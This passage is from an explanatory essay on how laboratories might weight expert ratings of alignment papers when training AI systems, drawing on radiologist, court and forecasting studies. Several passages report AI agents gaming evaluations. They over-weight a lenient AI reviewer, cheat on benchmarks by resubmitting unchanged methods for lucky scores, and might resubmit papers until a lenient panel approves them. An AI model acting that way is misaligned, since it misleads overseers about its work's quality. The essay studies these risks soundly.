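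Reviewers from a rival school may not judge reasons fairly. VariErr doesn't test this, because its annotators, Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, had similar training. Even so, they judged one another's reasons more harshly than their own. Keeping only the labels whose reasons most peers accepted would have removed at least 107 labels that an annotator who gave them still defended, about one in seven. Reviewers who reject a whole school's standard could easily remove more.

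Chew and colleagues propose a test that a laboratory could use here. They model the chance that judge $k$ accepts the reason that rater $i$ gave for item $j$ as

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{accept})=\alpha+u_i+v_k+w_j+t_{ik}$$

where $u_i$ accounts for how persuasive the rater's reasons are in general, $v_k$ for how lenient the judge is, and $w_j$ for how clear the item is. What remains is $t_{ik}$, which is positive when this judge accepts this rater's reasons more often than the other terms predict. If those terms vary a lot between pairs, the panel probably contains groups whose members understand one another better than they understand outsiders.

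The table below uses invented acceptance rates to show the difference between a group with weak reasons and two groups that favor their own.

| Reviewers | A's reasons, if B's are weaker | B's reasons, if B's are weaker | A's reasons, if each school favors its own | B's reasons, if each school favors its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 85% | 45% | 85% | 45% |
| School B | 80% | 40% | 50% | 80% |

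School A's reviewers behave identically in both cases, so a laboratory needs reviewers from both schools to tell the cases apart. Even the second pattern doesn't prove that anyone is unfair, because a reviewer may honestly reject a reason by applying a different standard.

Asking a more specific question would help. A rater from a rival school can judge whether a reason describes the paper accurately, and whether the verdict follows from the standard the original rater states, without sharing that standard. The schools should be expected to disagree about whether the standard is a good one. Cooper and colleagues' panel gives some reason for optimism, since some of its raters came to agree about the strength of a critique while holding opposite views of its conclusion.

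The laboratory could also use anchors to check for fairness, by planting the same factual mistake in reasons for and against a paper. Reviewers who catch it only in the reasons they dislike are not judging accuracy. Language models should not be assumed to be neutral reviewers or a fair sample of human opinion. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (2026) found that groups of models can imitate the overall spread of human labels on this kind of task but also make idiosyncratic judgments, and it warns against using them as direct replacements for people.

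The four measurements detect different causes of disagreement, as follows.

| Cause | Repeat ratings | Anchor items | Predictions of others' ratings | Reviewed reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless mistakes | Yes, after a long enough delay | Yes, if skill carries over to contested papers | Partly; accurate predictions make carelessness unlikely | Often, when the rater withdraws the reason |
| Strictness | No; a strict rater can be perfectly consistent | Yes, if the anchors include borderline papers | Partly, if the rater expects others to pass more papers | Yes, if the reason states how much evidence the rater wants |
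| A different standard | No; can only rule out noise as the explanation | Yes, together with agreement on contested papers | Partly; can show that the rater understands the other standard | Yes, if the reason states the standard |
| A fixed misunderstanding | No | Yes, if some anchors depend on it | On questions of fact, if an informed minority exists | Yes, if a reviewer doesn't share it |

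## Studies that separated experts' skill from their preferences

Researchers have tried to work out how much of the disagreement among radiologists, among Supreme Court justices and among forecasters comes from differences in skill. They either had better evidence than a table of ratings or made strong assumptions.

In the studies of radiologists and justices, "preference" means a cut-off for how sure someone must be before saying yes. That is closer to strictness than to viewpoint, because experts with different cut-offs would still agree if they knew all the facts. The forecasters disagree about the probability of future events. Those questions have right answers, but some won't be known for decades.

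### Radiologists who miss pneumonia

Some radiologists diagnose pneumonia much more often than others do in similar patients. They may be more cautious, or less able to tell an infection from a harmless shadow. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) point out that standard methods for studying such differences assume that preferences, such as caution, are the only cause. Their own method also allows for differences in skill.

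One study used chest X-rays from the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on who is working at the time, so over many patients, radiologists at the same hospital should see about the same share of people with pneumonia. Researchers can also identify some missed cases from the records, when a radiologist doesn't diagnose pneumonia and the patient turns out to have it soon afterwards.

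Let $S$ be the share of patients who have pneumonia, $D_j$ the share that radiologist $j$ diagnoses, and $M_j$ the share that radiologist $j$ misses. Then

$$\text{correct diagnoses}=S-M_j,\qquad \text{false alarms}=D_j-(S-M_j)$$

Near-random assignment makes $S$ about the same for everyone. In this invented example, three radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays, and each has 100 patients with pneumonia.

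| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Missed cases | Correct diagnoses | False alarms | Precision $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 2.85 |
| Y, more cautious | 150 | 10 | 90 | 60 | 2.78 |
| Z, less skilled | 150 | 30 | 70 | 80 | 1.87 |

Precision is a measure of skill. Suppose that each X-ray gives the radiologist a noisy impression of how ill the patient is. Precision is the distance between the average impressions of sick and healthy patients, divided by the standard deviation of the noise:

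$$\theta=\Phi^{-1}(\text{sensitivity})+\Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Guessing gives a precision of 0.

Y and Z have the same diagnosis rate, but their missed cases can show which of them is less skilled. More cautious radiologists miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, so among equally skilled radiologists, those who diagnose more should miss less. Chan and colleagues instead found that radiologists who diagnosed more also tended to miss more, which differences in caution alone can't explain.

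This reasoning depends on how patients are assigned. If X had 150 patients with pneumonia instead of 100, then with the same skill and caution X would miss 30 cases, make about 139 diagnoses, and look much like Z.

The records don't reveal false alarms in the same way, so $S$ is uncertain. If $S$ were 120 sick patients per 1,000 instead of 100, every radiologist in the table would have 20 more correct diagnoses and 20 fewer false alarms. The differences in their missed cases would stay the same, but the estimates of their skill would shift. Chan and colleagues therefore describe skill and preferences as partially identified, and they need a fuller model to estimate how much each contributes. In that model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions.

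Skill can also affect the cut-off. Chan and colleagues estimate that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, which makes it sensible for the less skilled ones to diagnose on weaker evidence. Suppose two radiologists both consider a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm, so they diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 10%. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a radiologist with a precision of 3 will diagnose it in 153 of 1,000 patients and miss 7 cases. One with a precision of 2 will diagnose it in 227 and miss 16. The second radiologist looks more cautious and makes more mistakes of both kinds, although the two have identical preferences.

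A lenient rater of alignment papers could be in the same position. If he knows he can't reliably tell good papers from bad ones, and thinks rejecting a good one is the worse mistake, he will pass most of them. Subtracting his average score would make him look as strict as his colleagues without making his ratings more informative. Chan and colleagues similarly find that improving skill works better than imposing a uniform decision guideline.

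Checking which patients later became ill can also reveal a mistake that every radiologist makes, such as missing the same kind of faint infection. A Dawid-Skene model would classify the patients with those infections as healthy.

### Supreme Court justices and the meaning of the law

No later event shows whether a Supreme Court justice voted correctly, so Iaryczower and Shum (2012), in *The Value of Information in the Court*, assumed a model of how justices decide and used it to estimate each justice's skill and leaning from votes. Their data were cases from the 1953 to 2008 terms in which all nine justices voted.

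In their model, the law in each case favors either the plaintiff (here, the side bringing the appeal) or the defendant, and nobody observes which. All nine justices start with the same probability $\rho$ that it favors the plaintiff. Each then forms a private impression of the case, with precision $\theta$, and votes for the plaintiff if the updated probability is at least $\pi$. A justice with $\pi=0.5$ is neutral, and one with a higher $\pi$ needs stronger evidence to vote for the plaintiff.

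The estimation has two steps, and the first is essentially the Dawid-Skene model for yes/no labels. For each justice, it estimates the probability $\gamma_1$ of a vote for the plaintiff when the law favors the plaintiff, and the probability $\gamma_0$ of the same vote when the law favors the defendant. For one kind of case, this means estimating 19 numbers, two for each of the nine justices plus $\rho$. Nine justices can produce 512 patterns of votes, which is in principle more than enough to estimate these numbers.

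The second step converts the two voting rates into skill and leaning. If justices care about casting the right vote themselves, the formulas reduce to

$$\theta=\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma_0)+\Phi^{-1}(\gamma_1),\qquad s^*=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma_0)}{\theta},\qquad \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,e^{\theta^2(s^*-1/2)}$$

Here $s^*$ is the weakest impression on which the justice votes for the plaintiff, on a scale where impressions average 0 when the law favors the defendant and 1 when it favors the plaintiff. The table shows estimates for two justices on the 1994–2004 court. They apply to economic cases between private parties about the meaning of a federal statute, where the lower courts had agreed. The shared starting probability for these cases is 61%.

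| | Breyer | Stevens |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the plaintiff when the law favors the plaintiff | 93% | 82% |
| Votes for the plaintiff when the law favors the defendant | 14% | 16% |
| Precision $\theta$ | 2.59 | 1.93 |
| Probability needed to vote for the plaintiff ($\pi$) | 47% | 63% |

In the model, Breyer is therefore better informed and close to neutral, while Stevens is less well informed and harder for a plaintiff to persuade. The model would also be fair to a strict rater of papers. The strict expert in the earlier example, who approves 60% of deserving papers and 2% of undeserving ones, gets a precision of 2.31, compared with 2.07 for an even-handed expert who is right 85% of the time.

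Iaryczower and Shum's main result is an estimate of how often the details of a case change a justice's vote. They compare each vote with the one that the starting probability and the justice's leaning would have produced on their own. On average the two differ about 44% of the time, ranging from 36% for Ginsburg to 53% for Burton. The average is 38% in cases about basic rights, where ideology probably matters more. These percentages don't measure how often the changed votes were correct.

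### What the court model has to assume

The most important assumption for a divided panel is that each case has one correct answer. Iaryczower and Shum acknowledge that their method seems to penalize "maverick" justices, because it assigns low precision to justices who often vote with the minority and have variable records. They therefore control for the type of case and for each justice's background, including judicial experience, the nominating president's party, and an ideology score based on newspaper editorials.

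Including ideology in the model probably doesn't solve the problem. In basic-rights cases, the three justices with the lowest average precision are Marshall (1.15), Brennan (1.16) and Ginsburg (1.31), all prominent liberals. The average is 2.02. All three score noticeably higher in economic cases (1.87, 1.66 and 2.30), where Ginsburg is above the average of 2.12. It seems more likely that they had a consistent view of basic rights that many of their colleagues rejected than that they were much worse at reading the law on basic rights. The model can still assign lower precision to liberals as a group, and its estimates for basic-rights cases do so.

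On the panel of seven A raters and three B raters, the same method would make this mistake on a larger scale, giving the A raters a precision of 2.07 and the B raters 0.35 even though the two groups are equally competent.

The model also assumes that the justices share a starting probability. This matters because $\pi$ and $\rho$ affect a justice's decision only through the combination

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

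so a higher cut-off has exactly the same effect as a lower starting probability. Stevens's estimated cut-off of 63% assumes that he started from 61%, like everyone else. He would have voted identically if he were neutral but believed that plaintiffs deserved to win only 48% of such cases. Iaryczower and Shum tried letting the starting probability vary between justices, but the resulting estimates were poorly behaved.

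This distinction is important in alignment research. One expert may reject a paper because most claimed solutions to deception have failed, and another because wrongly trusting an AI system would do so much harm. The model would give both a high cut-off, although the first expert relies on a belief that the laboratory could check against past results and the second is judging how harmful a mistake would be.

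Estimates of leaning depend just as heavily on what justices are assumed to want. A justice who cares only about casting the right vote relies on her own impression. One who cares about the court's ruling should vote as if the other eight were split four to four, because her vote decides the case only then, and should take account of what that split implies. For basic-rights cases of the same type on the 1994–2004 court, the first assumption gives all nine justices cut-offs between 45% and 52%, so they look nearly neutral. The second gives cut-offs between 16% and 18%, so they all look strongly inclined towards plaintiffs.

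The votes alone fit both accounts. But Iaryczower and Shum find that the characteristics of a justice's colleagues help predict the justice's votes on basic rights and criminal law, which favors the second account for those cases. The precision estimates are the same under both accounts.

The remaining assumption is that justices' impressions are independent once the correct answer is fixed, even though justices can discuss cases before voting. Iaryczower and Shum tested the opposite extreme, in which justices share all their information. If they did, two justices could differ only in their cut-offs, and their disagreements within one type of case would always run in the same direction. But in 41 similar basic-rights cases, disagreements ran in both directions for 68 of 72 pairs (counting each pair in both orders).

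The result is good evidence that the justices did not pool everything they knew and then differ only in strictness. It is weaker evidence for independence, because partial discussion or two different views of the law could also produce reversals. A laboratory could look for such reversals on its own panel.

In *Estimating Bayesian Decision Problems with Heterogeneous Expertise*, Hansen and colleagues (2015) re-estimated the Supreme Court data and concluded that interactions in the theoretical model can matter in practice. The formula for $\pi$ suggests a reason, because how far a leaning shifts someone's votes depends on how precise their information is. A catalogue of replications lists Iaryczower and Shum's results as computationally reproducible but with challenges to their robustness.

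### Forecasters and existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared 89 experts in relevant subjects with 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. From June to October 2022, both groups forecast threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, with incentives for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

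The median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The experts might be right because they know more about the subject, but they might also have chosen to work on these risks because they were already worried about them.

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have resolved and can serve as anchor items. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. According to the summary in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least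 accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The two groups did differ on AI progress. Both underestimated it, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
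|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios in each row, and the evidence would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. They are not, because faster progress in language models would make all four outcomes more likely. If they are closer to one question than to four, the evidence favors the experts by something like 3 to 1. The questions are also all about how quickly AI improves, so someone could have predicted every score correctly and still be wrong about whether highly capable AI systems will kill everyone.

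On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

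Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. This counts against the simple explanation that one side is worse at forecasting in general. Skill could still matter for long-run forecasts, because 38 questions are a noisy measure of it, and many of them concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend, so accuracy on these questions is weak evidence of who would recognize an unprecedented change in advance.

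### What months of argument changed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a more intensive discussion among 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version of that study, presents it as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The concerned group, all of them domain experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

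The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected even one of the best short-term questions they found to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the two groups, or about 5% of it. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project.

The two groups' estimates were closer for a longer period and a wider range of harms. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which introduces an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, also highlights how seriously some skeptics take risks on this scale. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI could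 do such damage and how extreme it would be, which a single question about 2100 does not reveal.

The two groups mean roughly the same thing by an existential catastrophe, so their dispute is about what will happen rather than about standards. Anyone alive in 2100 will know whether one happened. For now, though, the disagreement has much the same effect as a dispute about standards, because each group is consistent, neither has persuaded the other, and nobody can check the answer.

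The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. The results will show whether accuracy over five to eight years predicts views on long-run risk any better than accuracy over three years has.

### What a panel rating alignment research could use

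The three studies had different ways of checking the experts' judgments, and a laboratory can reproduce some of them more easily than others.

| Experts | What separated skill from preference | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Near-random assignment of patients, and later illness | The total number of sick patients |
| Justices | A model with one correct answer, a shared starting probability and independent impressions | Whether low precision means poor judgment or a different view of the law |
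| Forecasters | The answers to short-range questions | Whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range risks |

Fair assignment is relatively easy in a laboratory, which can give papers to experts at random or have all of them rate the same papers. Hospitals normally lack the resources to do this with X-rays. A laboratory can also collect ratings before any discussion, which makes independent impressions more plausible than they are for a court. It can distinguish a low starting probability from a high cut-off by asking experts both how likely the paper's claim is to be true and how likely it would have to be before they would approve the paper.

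Outcomes are harder to get, and they tend to appear on the opposite side from the radiologists' mistakes. A patient with untreated pneumonia comes back, but a good paper that the panel rejects may simply disappear. The mistakes that come to light are the approved papers whose results later fail. Fortunately, the algebra works in reverse. If all the experts rate the same papers, the number of sound papers is the same for everyone, so

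$$\text{sound papers rejected}=\text{all sound papers}-(\text{approved}-\text{approved papers that fail})$$

Suppose two experts each approve 40 of the same 100 papers, and follow-up work shows that 5 of the first expert's approvals and 15 of the second's were unsound. The second expert must also have rejected ten more sound papers than the first, even if nobody follows up the papers both rejected. Both approved the same number, so the difference isn't due to strictness. To learn this, the laboratory would have to check between 50 and 80 papers, depending on how many both experts approved. If each expert rated only 20 papers, a few lucky guesses could reverse their ranking.

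The follow-up must also settle the question that the experts were answering. For the paper that claims to stop a language model from deceiving its users, a replication would show whether the method works on the same model, and a test on a newer model would show whether the effect survives a modest increase in capability. Either result could reveal that an expert from any school was careless, but neither would settle whether the method would work on a system far more capable than its overseers. An expert who rejected the paper because they doubted the method would work on such a system could be right about that and wrong about the replication, or the reverse.

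## Expert ratings of alignment research as a training signal

Few alignment papers will have had follow-up tests by the time a laboratory wants to use expert ratings of them. If the laboratory trains an AI system on those ratings, the weight that a statistical model gives each expert affects what the system learns to write.

### From a vote to a reward

An aggregation model combines the experts' votes on each paper into one label, the reward model learns from the labels, and the AI system learns from the reward model. The experts' weights are used only in the first step, but both later steps depend on the resulting labels.

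On the panel of ten, the single-key model always gives the label that the seven A raters would have produced alone, and this label matches A's key on about 99% of papers. The table compares these labels with the number of experts who voted yes.

| Kind of paper | Share of all papers | Average share of yes votes | Labelled yes by the single-key model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both schools approve | 30% | 85% | 99% |
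| Only A approves | 20% | 64% | 99% |
| Only B approves | 20% | 36% | 1% |
| Neither approves | 30% | 15% | 1% |

A reward model trained on the vote shares can learn to rank papers that both schools approve above papers that only school A approves. A model trained on the labels can't learn this distinction, because both kinds of paper are almost always labelled yes. It learns school A's key, and its training data doesn't show that three competent experts objected.

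Keeping the single-key model's probabilities instead of its yes/no labels hardly helps. If six A raters favor a paper and one opposes it, the model gives a 99.99% probability of yes when all three B raters favor it and 99.96% when all three oppose it.

Suppose the AI system initially writes the four kinds of paper in the proportions shown, and training removes the papers that A's key rejects without changing the mix of the rest. Then B's key would reject 40% of the system's papers, and the reward model would score those as highly as the others. B's key could reject a larger share if papers that satisfy only A are easier to write than papers that satisfy both. For example, showing an effect in today's models may be easier than arguing convincingly that it would hold for far more capable ones.

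If B's standard is bad, the laboratory should want this result. Training on vote shares would reward the system for pleasing B raters, since papers that only B approves get 36% of the votes, compared with 15% for papers that neither school approves. But the discount is dangerous when B's standard catches errors that A's misses. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without sabotage by an AI system, automated alignment research could look compelling while containing critical errors that nobody detects, leaving developers wrongly confident that they have succeeded. A minority's consistent objections may be the only visible sign of such an error.

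### Competence weights and reward learning in Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, combined competence weighting with reward learning. They trained simulated robots to walk and run, using a crowd's preferences between pairs of short clips of the robots' movement. The crowd's label for pair $k$ comes from the spectral method of Parisi and colleagues:

$$\hat y_k=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i v_i\,f_i(x_k)\Bigr)$$

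Here $f_i(x_k)$ is +1 if user $i$ prefers the first clip and −1 if the user prefers the second, and $v_i$ is the user's weight. A neural network then learns to assign rewards to movements so that

$$P(\text{first clip preferred})=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

fits the crowd's labels, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards of the two clips. The robot trains to increase this learned reward and produces new clips, the crowd compares some of those, and the cycle repeats.

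The users were simulated too, and each judged clips by the task's true reward, but with some randomness, short-sightedness and accidental slips. Most had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12–37% that an earlier study found in people. Chhan and colleagues drew 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 users. In about 90% of crowds, the spectral weights produced fewer wrong labels than a majority vote, and they nearly always produced fewer than the crowd's best member. Most of the gains over majority voting were between 0 and 4 percentage points at every crowd size. The gains were largest when users' error rates varied most.

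Chhan and colleagues then trained robots with two crowds of 15. They chose one crowd in which the weights reduced label errors by about 4 points. Robots trained on that crowd's weighted labels performed better than those trained on its majority votes on all three tasks, and on two tasks they did nearly as well as robots trained on error-free preferences. In the other crowd, where weighting and majority voting labelled clips about equally well, the weights made little difference. Chhan and colleagues suggest that small gains compound, because a better reward early on leads to better behavior for the crowd to compare later. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from two hand-picked crowds, and the averages leave out the best two and worst two of every ten runs.

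The method assumes that most users share one goal and treats that goal's reward as the truth. Chhan and colleagues allow for other goals by redefining the "cartel" of Parisi and colleagues as a minority group whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's. They describe this group more charitably but use the same formula for the weights.

They tested whether the weights can reveal such a group, using a hopping robot and 15 simulated users. Eleven users preferred clips where the robot moved forward faster, and four preferred clips where it jumped higher. After 25,000 training steps, the weights separated the two groups, with the boundary near zero. A user with a negative weight who chose the higher jump would be counted as favoring the lower one.

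With 150 users, split 110 to 40, a clustering method found two groups from the weights alone. Chhan and colleagues then recomputed the labels separately for each inferred group, with error rates of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority. The weights that reduce a minority's influence can therefore help a laboratory find that minority, if someone examines them and records who gave each vote. Chhan and colleagues point out that public datasets of human preferences usually omit this record.

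After 100,000 steps, the separation had disappeared. The robot had trained on the average of the two goals' true rewards. By then its faster runs also tended to have higher jumps, so the two groups preferred the same clips. Chhan and colleagues did not train a robot on labels from a divided crowd, so their experiment doesn't show how much the minority would have lost.

### How training could change the next comparison

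The hopping robot example shows that how much two groups' answer keys agree depends on which items the groups compare, and training changes those items. The consequences for a panel of alignment experts are inferred from the algebra, not from an experiment.

Suppose training on A's labels works perfectly, and the laboratory asks the same ten experts to rate the system's new papers. All of the papers pass under A's key, and 60% pass under B's. With their usual mistakes, A raters vote yes on 85% of the papers and B raters on 57%. The system no longer produces papers that would pass only under B's key, so wherever the keys differ, the paper passes under A's and fails under B's. This makes the B raters look strict, and if the laboratory corrected for that by raising their scores, it would remove a real objection to the papers.

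The effect on the experts' weights depends on the method. A method that scores raters by their agreement with the majority would still favor school A, because A and B raters still agree on 54.9% of papers. The spectral method instead weights raters by how much their votes vary together. Once A's key approves every paper, A raters' votes differ only through unrelated mistakes, while B raters' votes still vary together because B's key still varies. If the two keys agree on 60% of the papers that A's key approves and 60% of those it rejects, a B rater's weight overtakes an A rater's when A's key approves about 86% of the papers, and is 2.7 times as large at 90%.

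Training towards A's standard could therefore make B raters look strict or unusually competent, even though no rater's judgment has changed. To guard against this, the laboratory can have the experts also rate papers that the trained system did not write, and estimate competence from those ratings.

### What surveys show about schools of alignment research

There is decent evidence that researchers disagree about AI risk and research priorities, but much less evidence that they form schools with distinct answer keys. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and describes two clusters of belief, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. He inferred the clusters from correlations between answers, without fitting a model that assigns people to groups. Only about ten respondents (9.3%) were safety researchers, so the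 survey provides little evidence about divisions within alignment research.

The survey shows how hard it is to separate competence from viewpoint. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already think the risks are exaggerated have little reason to read about them, and the survey can't show whether the skepticism or the unfamiliarity came first.

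Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical than researchers at frontier laboratories about explosive growth in AI capabilities, so a laboratory that recruited raters only from its own staff might miss one side of that disagreement.

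*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) gives the clearest indication of which standard most raters would apply. About 125 alignment researchers rated how promising they found different research directions. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. They also predicted one another's priorities accurately. Theorists would probably be a minority on a panel drawn from these respondents. But a researcher can find theory unpromising in general and still judge a theoretical paper fairly, so a ranking of research directions can't show which ratings of individual papers are correct. Berg and colleagues also recruited nearly all their respondents through posts on one online forum.

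A 2026 poll by CaML, a group that works on building compassion into AI systems, included a question more relevant to how experts might judge a paper. On a scale from −5 to +5, 14 researchers rated the claim that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools. The average was +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Someone who strongly accepts the claim would probably be less impressed by a paper that detects deception with such tools. The panel disagreed even more, with a standard deviation of 3.2, about whether work on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) matters more at the margin than work on existential risks. But a wide spread doesn't show that there are two camps, and CaML warns that its panel is probably more interested in s-risks and animal welfare than alignment researchers generally are.

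Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, give a reason to expect conflicting keys. They distinguish three ideals called alignment: AI systems that reliably do what their developers want, systems that don't worsen harmful social trends, and systems that don't try to take over. Work that serves one ideal can set back another. For example, reducing a model's false statements limits misinformation, but someone worried about a takeover may object that it makes the model more capable. On papers of this kind, the correlation between two schools' keys could be negative, and a single-key model would then count one school's approval as disapproval. Jha and colleagues recommend separate reviewer pools for different areas of alignment, and point to evidence that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite work from their own field. Their argument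 is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often reviewers disagree in this way.

Another survey, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), had 53 experts rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability, but it was not designed to reveal schools of thought. The experts chose areas they knew and made 546 assessments in all, about five per area. If they had chosen at random, two experts would have had only about one area in common. Because they chose by expertise, each area's average also depends on who works in it. Only three experts rated the top-ranked area, and all three gave it the maximum of 5 for importance.

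These surveys summarize opinions as averages, spreads and correlations. They don't estimate separate answer keys or how accurately each expert applies one, so a laboratory can use them to decide which experts to invite, but not how to weight their votes.

### How experts and benchmarks have judged AI-produced research

Recent evaluations of AI-produced research have used either a few very well-informed judges or no judges at all. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's version as if for a top conference. The two versions scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, but the reviewers criticized their reasoning, writing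 and choice of data.

The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in unusual depth. But they knew that an AI system had written it, and they might have preferred their own approach. Each paper had only one score sheet, so the ratings can't separate a reviewer's competence from their viewpoint. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged the risk of bias, published the reviews, and recommended that people with diverse views conduct such evaluations. A biased standard probably isn't the main reason for the low scores, because AI reviewers independently raised many of the same criticisms.

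The agents' use of those AI reviewers also shows how a system seeking approval might exploit disagreement between reviewers. One reviewing tool was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of research quality could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results). They can't tell whether the AI reviewers are close to being reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right.

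Benchmarks avoid disagreement among raters about each result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result that it closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{optimum}-\text{baseline}}$$

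The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve results on one of them. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

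This worked because the failures were already measurable. People still chose the benchmarks, and an expert who thinks tests on small models are weak evidence about far more capable systems could dispute that choice without disputing any score. Objective scores didn't prevent gaming either. Chen and colleagues detected and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. In some, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. An AI system trained on expert ratings could similarly resubmit a paper until it drew a lenient panel.

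### A rating design for two suspected schools

If a laboratory suspects that its experts belong to two schools, it needs at least three raters from each to estimate every rater's competence using only the ratings from that rater's own school. It should record the suspected schools before anyone votes, perhaps by asking the experts what would make them reject a paper. The following design would give it labels for 200 papers.

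| Part of the design | Papers | Ratings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common block, rated by all six experts | 50 | 300 | Compare agreement within and between schools |
| Repeats, several weeks later | 20 from the block | 120 | Measure each expert's consistency |
| Anchor items, ten proposed by each school | 20 | 120 | Measure competence on known answers |
| Other papers, one rater from each school | 150 | 300 | Provide more training labels |
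| Total | | 840 | |

Each school should be able to veto the other's anchors. The common block should include papers by people and by earlier AI systems. The laboratory should keep some of these papers for later rounds so that training doesn't change all the items used to compare raters.

Fifty common papers are enough to detect a substantial difference in standards. If the keys agree on 80% of papers and every expert's accuracy is 85%, the three B raters will be unanimous on 62% of the common papers. A single-key model that follows A's key predicts 38%, a gap of about 3.4 standard errors. The estimate of how often the keys agree would still be rough. If they actually agree on 60% of papers, the estimate's standard error is about 9 percentage points, even if the laboratory already knows the experts' competence.

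The laboratory should report results separately for each school, for example "three of three in A, none of three in B", and it can train a reward model for each. When the schools disagree, the laboratory has to choose whose answer key counts, because this can't be estimated. If it wants papers that satisfy both schools, it could combine the two rewards with a geometric mean, as Chen and colleagues did with benchmarks. Approval rates of 85% and 15% would then give 36% instead of the ordinary average of 50%. Using the geometric mean comes close to giving each school a veto, including a school whose answer key is wrong.

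### Costs and the case for simple averages

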